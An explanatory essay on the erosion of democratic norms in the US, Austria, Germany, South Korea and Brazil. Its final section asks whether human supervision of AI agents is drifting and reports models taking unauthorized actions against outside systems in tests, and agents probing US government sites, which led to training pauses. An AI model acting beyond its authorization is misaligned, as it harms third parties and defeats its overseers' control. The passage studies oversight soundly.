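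A general-election penalty for supporting Trump can fail to deter individual members. Suppose that openly opposing him reduces a member's chance of renomination from 98 to 60 percent but adds 3 points in the general election. In a safe district, the member would almost certainly win in November without those points, so the chance of keeping the seat also falls from about 98 to 60 percent. In an evenly divided district, suppose the points raise the chance of winning in November from 50 to 75 percent. The overall chance of keeping the seat still falls, from 49 percent (0.98 × 0.50) to 45 percent (0.60 × 0.75). The party would win more divided districts if its nominees opposed Trump, but each member there is still slightly safer supporting him.

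The weakest part of this explanation is the claim that primary voters prefer deniers in general. Malzahn and Hall estimated that deniers running for state office gained about 2 points in primaries, with a margin of error from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 8. *Denying Democracy* found that House incumbents who accepted the 2020 result did not face more competitive primaries, while prominent critics of the deniers mostly lost theirs, so Republicans could apparently accept the result without much risk in their primaries if they did so quietly.

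Party leaders punished some election deniers. *The Consequences of Elite Action Against Elections* (Porter, Harden and colleagues, 2025) compared state legislators who had acted against the 2020 result with similar Republicans who had not. Those who had spread fraud claims online or signed letters against certification faced almost no penalty. The 16 who had gone to the Capitol on January 6 were about 8 percentage points less likely to advance from their next primary, and they lost party funding and connections with party leaders, though these estimates are very uncertain because the group is so small. Virginia's Amanda Chase, for instance, received $24,069 from her party for her 2023 campaign, down from $77,778 in 2019, and narrowly lost the primary.

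Democrats also put winning ahead of the norm in some 2022 primaries. *Political Parties and Loser's Consent in American Politics* points out that they gave financial support to Republican election deniers. House Democrats helped John Gibbs defeat Peter Meijer, one of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump, because they expected Gibbs to be easier to beat. Gibbs lost in November, so the tactic won a seat, but it also helped remove a Republican who had suffered politically for opposing Trump.

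By 2026, Trump's influence over primaries extended well beyond the Republicans who had voted to impeach him. Beaumont and Brook report that Representative Thomas Massie, Senator John Cornyn and five Indiana state senators all lost to challengers he had endorsed, although his candidates for governor lost in Iowa and Georgia. Turnout may partly explain his influence. Dan Butler found that Republicans who had backed Trump's 2024 rivals were much less likely to vote in the 2026 primaries (WashU, 2026).

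Suppose 70 percent of a party's supporters back its leader and 30 percent do not. If the second group votes in primaries at half the rate of the first, backers will make up 82 percent of primary voters. Politicians who judge their party by its primaries will then think the leader's critics are rarer than they are.

### Changed convictions and strategic silence

A politician who stops condemning a violation may have changed their mind about it, or may still object but consider it unwise to say so. Comparing public and private statements can help distinguish the two. Michael Tackett's October 2024 biography of McConnell quotes him calling Trump a "despicable human being" in private after the 2020 election. When the remark became public, McConnell did not retract it, but said that he and other former critics of Trump were now on the same team. This is good evidence that his endorsement did not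 reflect a higher opinion of Trump, though an old remark can't establish what he thought in 2024.

McConnell and Cassidy both seem to have accommodated Trump as a tactic, judging by how they behaved once the pressure eased. After stepping down as leader, McConnell voted against several of Trump's cabinet nominees in 2025. Cassidy tried to make peace with Trump before the primary, but after losing it he said he did not regret his vote to convict.

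Silence is harder to interpret. In a 2023 interview, Steve Scalise, another House Republican leader, declined several times to say that the 2020 election was not stolen. He may have doubted the result, or he may have wanted to avoid offending people who did. Listeners could not tell which, so his silence could weaken the perceived norm either way. The reason for a leader's silence matters more for whether the norm can recover, because leaders who still privately accept the result could condemn the next violation once it became safe, while those who have come to believe the fraud claims would see no violation to condemn.

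### When condemnation helps the norm-breaker

Leaders who keep condemning norm-breakers can also fail. In *Political challengers and norm erosion in advanced democracies*, Hinterleitner and Sager (2022) studied conflicts between established parties and the far right in Austria and Germany. They argue that condemnation backfires when a provocation is ambiguous and the offender has democratic credentials, such as experience in government or a record of ordinary policy work. The offender can then claim an innocent meaning and present the condemnation as persecution.

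The main comparison is Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ). In 1979 its leader Alexander Götz, a former Nazi, said that the popular Social Democratic chancellor had "glue in the brain". The insult was plain, and Götz had no democratic record to point to. The Social Democrats campaigned against him as unfit for democracy, and he soon stepped down. His successor said the party had learned its lesson.

In 1995 Jörg Haider, a later FPÖ leader, said "my dear friends" when addressing a gathering that included veterans of the SS, the Nazi paramilitary force. By then the party had expelled some radicals and served in government. When opponents called him a neofascist and demanded his resignation, Haider accused them of insulting Austria's parents and grandparents and reminded them that they had dealt with the FPÖ when former Nazis led it. He did not apologize, and further provocations followed.

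Hinterleitner and Sager found the same pattern in Germany in 2017, when Björn Höcke of the AfD called Berlin's Holocaust memorial a "memorial of shame". Höcke said he had meant only that it commemorated a shameful past. Some AfD politicians began to criticize such remarks after other parties called for the domestic intelligence agency to monitor the AfD, which suggests that a credible formal penalty worked better than outrage.

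These cases show how condemnation can fail, but they don't establish that silence would have done better. Götz also lost an election, which may have ended his leadership even without the criticism, and Haider's party was gaining voters for many reasons. Brady and Effron's experiments suggest that visible outrage can keep people from growing more lenient, so ignoring Haider might have weakened the norm faster. Hinterleitner and Sager recommend mild responses or none to transparent provocations, and strong ones to severe violations. They also exclude heavily polarized countries from their theory, because people there interpret almost any statement along party lines. Their findings therefore provide little evidence about whether Republican leaders should have condemned January 6 more or less loudly.

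### Refusing to share power

Austrian and German party leaders have a stronger sanction than American ones because they can refuse to form a coalition. In 1986 the Austrian Social Democrats were governing with the FPÖ when its convention elected Haider leader amid shouts of "Sieg Heil". They ended the coalition immediately, although they needed the FPÖ for their majority. The FPÖ's vote share still nearly doubled at the election that November, but the decision kept the party out of national government until 2000, when the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) formed a coalition with it.

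The ÖVP came close to governing under an FPÖ chancellor in 2025. The FPÖ had won the September 2024 election with about 29 percent of the vote, but the ÖVP's leader, Karl Nehammer, refused to govern with the FPÖ's leader, Herbert Kickl. When Nehammer's talks with other parties collapsed in January, he resigned. His successor, Christian Stocker, had called Kickl a security risk but abandoned that refusal and opened negotiations with him. The ÖVP's alternatives had become worse, since it now faced the prospect of a new election, while Kickl had done nothing in those few days to make himself more acceptable. The talks failed in February, partly over control of the interior ministry, and Stocker became chancellor of a three-party government without the FPÖ.

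German Christian Democrats tested their exclusion of the AfD the same winter. In November 2024 their leader, Friedrich Merz, proposed that the mainstream parties bring to a vote only measures they had agreed on, so that none would pass with the AfD's votes. In January 2025, after a fatal knife attack by an Afghan asylum seeker, he introduced a nonbinding motion on migration that passed because the AfD supported it. Former chancellor Angela Merkel publicly criticized him. Two days after the motion passed, a bill he brought failed when some Christian Democrats and Free Democrats withheld their votes.

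Merz then ruled out a coalition with the AfD and formed one with the Social Democrats after the February election. He had relaxed the norm against relying on the AfD's votes but kept the norm against governing with it. The second norm has become harder to keep as the AfD has grown, because the other parties must form coalitions with partners they agree with less.

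## When flagrant violations provoke a backlash

Party leaders and voters find it easier to unite against a violation that is clearly not ordinary politics. South Korea's parliament overturned President Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law decree within hours in December 2024, and about nine in ten Brazilians condemned the attack on their government's buildings in January 2023. Courts later gave long prison sentences to Yoon and to Jair Bolsonaro, the former Brazilian president whose supporters carried out the attack. But the share of South Koreans who call the decree an insurrection has fallen by 14 percentage points in two years, and many Brazilians who condemned the attack wanted to spare Bolsonaro punishment. A flagrant violation can strengthen a norm, but there is little evidence about what makes the effect last.

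### Why an obvious breach can strengthen a norm

People can disagree about whether a subtle act is a violation. Suppose each of 100 legislators will resist a president only if she expects at least 60 colleagues to join her. If only 50 of them see a new retirement age for judges as an attack on the courts, those 50 stay quiet. If soldiers surround the building, nearly all of them see an attack and know that the others see it too, so they resist. The soldiers' arrival also gives them an obvious moment to act, unlike a slow series of small changes. This may partly explain why Yeung's participants turned against a governor sooner when the worst action came first.

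Open resistance can then strengthen the perceived norm, as the public reaction to the *Dobbs* abortion ruling seems to have done. People may also come to value democracy more after seeing that they could lose it.

Flagrant violations don't provoke a backlash if most people like what they achieve. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr 2025) describes El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, who declared a state of emergency in 2022 and has jailed about 2 percent of the population, many without due process. His approval has stayed above 80 percent, apparently because Salvadorans credit him with subduing the gangs.

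### Support for democracy after democracy declines

In many countries, voters want less government spending after it rises and more after it falls. Political scientists call this pattern thermostatic. *In the Mood for Democracy?* (Claassen 2023) corrects a 2020 study that tested whether support for democracy behaves the same way. The 2020 study combined 1,391 national surveys, which asked 52 questions about democracy and its alternatives, into yearly estimates of public support. It covered 135 countries over up to 30 years and used V-Dem's measure of democracy.

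In simplified form, the model is

change in support = *β*₁ × (change in democracy) + *β*₂ × (last year's level of democracy) + other terms.

*β*₂ should be positive if democracy creates its own demand, and *β*₁ should be negative if support is thermostatic. Claassen estimates *β*₁ at −0.061, with an uncertainty interval from about −0.11 to −0.01. A fall of one standard deviation in democracy would therefore raise support by 0.061 standard deviations that year, enough to move a country from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. The estimate of *β*₂ is positive, but the effect disappears when the model also accounts for corruption.

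Venezuela fits the thermostatic pattern well. Support for democracy rose there after Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and began to dismantle democratic institutions.

The finding is weaker evidence about norm violations than it appears. The model assumes that gains and losses in democracy have equal and opposite effects, so countries where support fell as democracy grew could account for much of the result. The public reacted to changes in checks on the executive and in individual rights, but not to changes in the quality of elections. The study therefore gives little reason to expect a backlash against a leader who refuses to concede.

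Hu, Tai and Solt argue in *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change* that the result depends on how researchers code the surveys. Pew, for example, asked people how important it is to live in a country with honest elections. Suppose 50 percent answer "very important" and 35 percent "somewhat important". Support for democracy is then 50 or 85 percent, depending on whether the second answer counts. If a crisis moves 10 percent of respondents from "somewhat" to "very important", support rises to 60 percent if only "very important" counts and stays at 85 if both answers do. Researchers must also decide what to do with people who don't answer. They could count them as opponents of democracy or as supporters, leave them out, or assume they oppose whatever system they live under.

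Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with all 16 combinations of four ways to code the answers and four ways to treat missing ones. None of the 16 analyses showed a statistically significant fall in support after democracy grew, and 11 showed a significant rise within three decades, as the older theory predicts. Hu and colleagues had also found two errors in the original data. Claassen corrected these and kept his conclusions, but the correction does not address the larger objection about coding. It is still unclear whether publics generally rally to democracy when it declines.

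### Supporters who cool toward their own party

A backlash is most dangerous to a leader when it includes his own supporters. They seldom vote for the other side, but they may still feel less loyal. Three survey experiments with about 8,800 Americans, conducted between December 2021 and December 2022, measured both vote switching and loss of loyalty.

In the first, participants imagined that a party had won an election in their state. Some read that it had won fairly, and others that it had spread misinformation or committed mail-ballot fraud. When their own party had cheated, the share who said they would vote for the other party next time rose by only 6 percentage points. But participants' attachment to their own party fell by 28 points on a 100-point scale, and they felt 8 points warmer toward the other party.

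The second experiment replaced ballot fraud with gerrymandering, which means drawing districts to favor one party. Attachment fell by only 4 points and votes for the other party rose by 2. This fits the idea that obvious violations provoke a stronger reaction, although fraud is also more serious. In the third experiment, participants read about the gerrymandering in a mock article from Fox News or MSNBC. Attachment fell about twice as much when the article came from the channel on their own side, but that difference could be due to chance.

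These figures probably overstate what happens in politics. Participants knew for certain that their party had cheated, and they rated the parties immediately after reading about it, in response to a question about the text. Real supporters can decide that the accusation is false, or even that the other party was the one that cheated. In the first experiment, people who read about cheating by the other party became 7 points more attached to their own. Still, Eady and colleagues' study of Republicans on Twitter found a loss of attachment that lasted at least two months. Most participants who abandoned their party's candidate preferred an independent to the other party when they had that choice, so surveys that offer only two candidates will miss some of the disapproval.

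### South Korea since December 2024

Yoon declared martial law on television late on December 3, 2024. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that lawmakers got past soldiers and police blockading the National Assembly and voted to repeal the decree, forcing the cabinet to lift it. The vote was unanimous and included eighteen members of Yoon's own People Power Party (PPP). Most of the party then boycotted the first impeachment vote, but a second succeeded on December 14 with some PPP support.

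The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and his liberal rival Lee Jae Myung won the early election that followed. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. His appeal is pending. Prosecutors are asking for the death penalty, and the ruling is due on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). A separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his guards to resist arrest, became final in July 2026. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports a third case, in which judges found that he had sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

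Few leaders have been punished so quickly and severely, yet the public's judgment has softened. Lim (2026), in *'12.3 계엄은 내란이다' 57%*, reports Gallup Korea polls on whether the martial law decree was an insurrection. The share who said yes fell from 71 percent a week after the decree to 64 percent just after the life sentence in February 2026 and 57 percent that November. The decline was concentrated among people under 60.

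| Said the decree was an insurrection | December 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71% | 57% |
| Under 30 | 75% | 48% |
| 30s | 79% | 50% |
| 40s | 84% | 67% |
| 50s | 83% | 71% |

If each of these four age groups makes up about a sixth of adults, and people over 60 make up the remaining third, the older group must have stayed at about 53 percent. Older South Koreans are among the PPP's most reliable voters, so the party's traditional base does not seem to explain the decline. The younger groups had been much more critical of Yoon at the start.

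Opinion within Yoon's camp is harder to trace. In November 2026, 30 percent of conservatives called the decree an insurrection and 60 percent said it was not one, but a single poll can't show whether their views have changed. Support for the PPP has partly recovered, from 24 percent in the week of the impeachment to 30 percent in November 2026, according to Gallup Korea. That left it 7 points behind Lee's Democratic Party.

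People who stopped calling the decree an insurrection may still oppose it, since someone could believe that Yoon acted illegally without believing that he committed a crime as serious as insurrection. *“계엄은 내란” 2년새 14%P 뚝* (Park, 2026) attributes the decline to fatigue with the issue and a wish to restrain the ruling party. Half the public disapproved of Lee's performance in the November poll, and some of them may have rejected the word because his party uses it. Election results also give little sign that voters forgave the PPP quickly. *南韓戒嚴風暴2週年* (udn Global, 2026) notes that progressives won both the presidential and the later local elections by wide margins, even as fewer people called the decree an insurrection.

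The parties still disagree about how to remember the decree. On the second anniversary, Lee's government held the first official commemoration, and Lee promised to punish those involved and seek constitutional safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026). PPP leaders stayed away. The party's leader in parliament wrote that its lawmakers had "reflected deeply", and some apologized individually, but the chairman made no statement about the decree, according to IANS's *South Korea* (2026). Voters who look to the PPP for guidance therefore have no clear signal that martial law was unacceptable.

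### Brazil since January 2023

On January 8, 2023, a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president, supporters of Bolsonaro stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace. Many wanted the army to overturn Lula's election victory. The next day the heads of all three branches of government jointly condemned the attack. They included Arthur Lira, the speaker of the lower house, who had been an ally of Bolsonaro.

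The public also condemned the attack, and most people continued to. The polling company Quaest found that 94 percent of Brazilians disapproved of it in February 2023, 89 percent at the end of that year and 86 percent at the end of 2024. These figures are not directly comparable with South Korea's, because people can disapprove of an attack without accepting a legal label for it.

In June 2023 Brazil's electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030, a step the US Senate had failed to take against Trump. In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of plotting a coup, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison.

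Brazilians were much more divided over punishing Bolsonaro than over the attack meant to help him. In a Datafolha poll that September, 54 percent opposed an amnesty for him and 39 percent favored one. If 86 percent still disapproved of the attack, at least 25 percent of Brazilians must have both disapproved of it and wanted an amnesty for him. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two pollsters, taken nine months apart. Some of these people may have thought he had no part in the attack, and others that the court was biased or the sentence too long.

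Bolsonaro's allies in Congress first sought an amnesty, then settled for a bill to shorten his sentence and those of the rioters. Congress passed it in December 2025, and Lula vetoed it on the third anniversary of the attack. The Quaest polls ended before the trial, so they can't show whether the conviction reinforced public disapproval or made Bolsonaro's supporters see him as a victim. Writing before the verdict, Bianchi and colleagues thought that efforts to indict senior officials had strained relations with the military and done little to reduce polarization, and many Brazilians still believed Bolsonaro's false claims of a rigged election.

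### Recoveries that do not last

Bianchi and colleagues doubt that democratic recoveries generally last. They examined countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back, and counted a recovery as lasting if the country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, did not fall by more than 0.05 in the next five years. About four in five recoveries before 1994 met this standard, but by their account nearly 90 percent of those since then have not.

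The paper's percentages don't quite match its case counts, but recalculating them supports the same conclusion. The paper lists 21 recoveries after 1994, five of which ended in 2022, too recently for a five-year test. Only two of the other 16 passed, those in Mali and Malawi, for a failure rate of 88 percent. Both countries had ceased to be democracies by the sixth year.

They give three reasons. Loyalists of the old government keep important posts, as in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal and a president sympathetic to the Law and Justice party obstructed reforms after the party lost power in 2023. The new leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, took office in 2021 promising democratic reform, but his government later prevented opposition parties from organizing. Finally, foreign governments now put less pressure on leaders to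 respect democratic rules.

The failure rate probably exaggerates the danger for South Korea and Brazil. Countries enter the analysis only if they have already lost their democracy once, which means many of them were fragile, whereas South Korea and Brazil kept holding competitive elections. The test also counts a slip from 0.70 to 0.64 as a failure, just as it counts a coup. And it measures institutions, which can weaken for reasons unrelated to what citizens will tolerate. But South Korea's history is a reason for caution, because V-Dem records a decline and recovery there between 2008 and 2017, and Yoon declared martial law seven years later.

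### What might make a reassertion last

A fast response can stop a power grab without making democratic norms secure. In December 2022 Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, tried to dissolve Congress and rule by decree, and Congress removed him the same day. According to Bianchi and colleagues, legislators then expanded their own powers, brought the Constitutional Court under their influence and shielded themselves from corruption investigations. Removing Castillo had protected their own positions, so they could have done it while caring little about democracy.

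Punishment by courts keeps a violator out of power and warns other politicians. It doesn't prevent opinion from softening, since the share of South Koreans who believed there had been an insurrection fell as much in the nine months after the life sentence as in the fourteen months before it. It might have fallen further without the trials, but two countries are too few to tell. In Sri Lanka, a failed power grab did its beneficiaries little harm. In 2018 President Maithripala Sirisena dismissed the prime minister and appointed a former president, Mahinda Rajapaksa, in his place. Sirisena had to reverse the decision, but Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency a year later.

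Unity among party leaders may matter more for public opinion, but it is hard to maintain while the violator has many supporters, as Republicans found after January 6. Having many supporters also makes an amnesty more likely, so whether a court's punishment lasts can depend on the next election.

These conditions are too closely connected for a handful of cases to separate their effects. Even if each of the four (speed, punishment, unity and the loss of a base) were either present or absent, there would be 16 combinations, and the United States, South Korea, Brazil, Peru and Sri Lanka can cover at most five. The cases are also a biased sample, because all five power grabs failed. Where a leader succeeds, opponents may be in prison and people may be afraid to answer pollsters honestly, so a backlash could be just as strong but go unrecorded. The two most recent cases are only two and four years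 old, so it is too soon to know how either country would respond to another attempt.

Countries can rely less on public memory by changing the law while condemnation is still strong. In 2024 Germany wrote the structure of its Constitutional Court into the constitution, so a governing party now needs a two-thirds majority to change it. South Korea's constitutional safeguards had been promised but not yet adopted when Lee spoke on the second anniversary of the decree.

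## Whether standards for AI autonomy are drifting

Some researchers worry that people are getting used to AI systems acting without supervision, much as citizens might get used to violations of democratic norms. The evidence is mixed. Experienced users of one coding tool let it run without approval about twice as often as beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. AI companies have weakened some of their safety commitments, yet in 2026 they tightened other rules after their models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. The comparison with politics is imperfect, because people can have good reason to trust AI systems more as the systems become more reliable, whereas refusing to concede an election does not become safer with repetition.

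### Agents and levels of approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving or checking each step. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five levels by the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, and at the highest level an observer who can do little more than watch and stop the agent.

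The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask permission before every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a coding tool that instead passes the final approval to a separate reviewer agent, so an action may count as checked even though no person has seen it.

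### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) reports that NASA officials repeatedly approved flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In Vaughan's account, shuttles kept returning safely with damaged seals, so engineers came to regard the damage as acceptable, and officials did not think they were taking reckless risks.

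Twenty-four shuttle missions had returned safely before that launch, but that record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each flight had a 10 percent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 8 percent of the time.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, summarizes his argument that when organizations get away with relaxing their safety rules, the relaxed attitude starts to become part of their culture. Willison had long worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system reads. He wondered whether anyone would take the problem seriously before it caused an economic disaster.

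*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the systems that run society until the loss becomes an existential catastrophe. This would not require a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI, because ordinary incentives would lead people to hand over one task after another.

Both arguments have critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policy changes. Even on that view, people have to exercise that control, so how they supervise agents in practice matters.

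### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions with its models between late 2025 and early 2026. The table gives its main figures on Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

| Measure | Lower experience or earlier date | Higher experience or later date |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
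| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Turn length exceeded by only 1 turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

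The rise in automatic approval may reflect which users stayed rather than individual users becoming more trusting, since people who reach 750 sessions probably liked the tool from the start. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users use automatic approval and 80 approve by hand. If 50 of those 80 quit, 20 of the remaining 50 users use automatic approval, so the rate doubles from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their habits. Some users may also have wanted automatic approval all along and needed a few weeks to find the setting.

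Interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision too. About a third of them supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user had enough help to continue alone. If the same proportion applies to experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3 percent of turns.

Manual approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone is paying attention. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* highlights a figure of 93 percent for the share of permission requests that users approve. Careful and inattentive reviewers could both have that approval rate. Suppose 5 of 100 requests are faulty. A careful reviewer rejects all 5 plus 2 harmless ones, while a bored reviewer rejects 7 at random and usually catches none of the faulty ones. A company could distinguish between them by inserting a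 few requests it knows to be faulty and seeing how many its reviewers catch. If most reviewers are bored, switching to automatic approval removes little real oversight.

Among the wider group of customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. This is the least reassuring result, because mistakes are probably harder to spot in complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. It found that only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. But these figures rely on Claude's classifications, which sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

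### AI-written code and research

AI systems also do much more of the work at the companies that build them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher share than The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (June 2026). The Next Web article also described an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, in which Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. By August, AI assistance had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not think it had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

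These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it does unchecked. If engineers read every line before using it, Claude could write all of Anthropic's code with little autonomy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users typically decide what to do and Claude decides how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject well. This counts somewhat against the idea that people delegate out of ignorance, since experts are better able to judge the result.

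Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations involved delegating consequential work. Without a comparable figure from an earlier year, we can't tell whether people have become more willing to delegate such work.

### Telling drift from justified trust

Less checking is reasonable if an agent makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, people check 80 percent of them, and 5 percent of its actions are faulty. A year later, a better agent takes 1,000 actions, people check 60 percent of them, and 1 percent of its actions are faulty. The table is based on the assumptions that a check always catches a fault and that faults are equally common among checked and unchecked actions.

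| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Actions that people check | 80 | 600 |
| Unchecked actions | 20 | 400 |
| Share of actions that are faulty | 5% | 1% |
| Unchecked faults | 1 | 4 |
| Unchecked faults per 1,000 actions | 10 | 4 |

Whether supervision has become worse depends on the measure. Each action is safer than before, and people do more than seven times as much checking, but four faults now get through instead of one. People would have to check 900 of the 1,000 actions to keep that number at one.

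If the faults are small and each action is useful, the fault rate per action is the better measure, and the second year is an improvement. If a single fault could do enormous damage, the total number of faults matters more. Expected harm per action can also rise while the fault rate falls, if faults become more severe. For example, if people give the better agent more important work and each fault does three times as much harm, a fault rate at 40% of the first year's level produces 20% more expected harm per action (0.4 × 3 = 1.2).

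Trust is justified when people check less because they have evidence that unchecked actions do less harm, and would check more if that evidence changed. Standards have drifted when people accept more risk for the same benefit only because they have become used to it. Both reduce checking, so researchers need to hold the risk constant to tell them apart. They could describe an agent with a stated fault rate and the harm each fault does, ask people how many of its actions someone should check, and repeat the question every year. If the answers became more lenient, a change in the agent's reliability could not explain it. Bright Line Watch uses fixed descriptions of imaginary countries for the same purpose with experts on democracy.

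Another test would be how users behave after an update makes an agent less reliable. Users whose trust depended on evidence would go back to approving actions by hand once they noticed, but users who had merely stopped paying attention would not.

Anthropic's data do not establish whether standards are drifting. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell by 39 percent. The drop in interventions may reflect justified trust, but that depends on the starting success rate, which Anthropic did not give. If success rose from 40 to 80 percent, failures fell by two-thirds, much more than interventions did. If it rose from 20 to 40 percent, failures fell by only a quarter, less than interventions did. The comparison is rough because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention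 figure covers all sessions.

Anthropic also argues that people grant its models less autonomy than the models can handle. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually trying more with tools they already had. But drifting standards would also produce a gradual increase, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

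### What companies have promised

Companies' written commitments are easier to compare over time than users' habits, and some have become weaker. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A February 2026 revision dropped that strict requirement, partly because the company thought pausing would do little good if its competitors carried on. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

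A company can relax a rule it still believes in because it fears falling behind, just as voters can support a norm-breaker they disapprove of because the other party seems worse. These changes therefore don't necessarily mean that either company had come to see the risks as acceptable.

OpenAI's texts became stricter during 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. By August, OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a new condition for the company's most advanced training runs, stating that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing" them.

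A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard. The September text therefore requires more than the earlier ones, but how much it requires depends on what documentation the company accepts as adequate.

### The pauses of 2026

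OpenAI had begun the rewrite after one of its unreleased models gained access to outside systems during a cybersecurity test. On August 18 the company announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. A second reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability the company classifies as critical.

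OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September, after its agents had acted on federal government websites in ways nobody had requested. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. In October OpenAI resumed training with tighter security and no internet access for its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

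Anthropic and its outside testers made similar changes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity test 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and in nine runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute no longer allows internet access in such tests by default, as it once did. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and three others partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By October the company had suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, after finding further cases, described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

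The new restrictions are evidence against a steady drift toward more autonomy. At least in these tests and training runs, companies and evaluators allowed internet access, saw what happened, and withdrew it. They also published much of the embarrassing evidence. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. The restrictions also cover research and testing, so they don't limit how much autonomy a customer gives an agent at work.

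The public seems to favor more caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults that ran from September 24 to 28 and was already under way when OpenAI announced its second pause. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans), and 8 percent said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

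A single poll can't show whether these views have changed. Its questions were also about the country's AI industry, not respondents' own habits, and someone who wants the government to keep AI under control may still approve every request from an AI agent on their laptop.

### How the political mechanisms might apply

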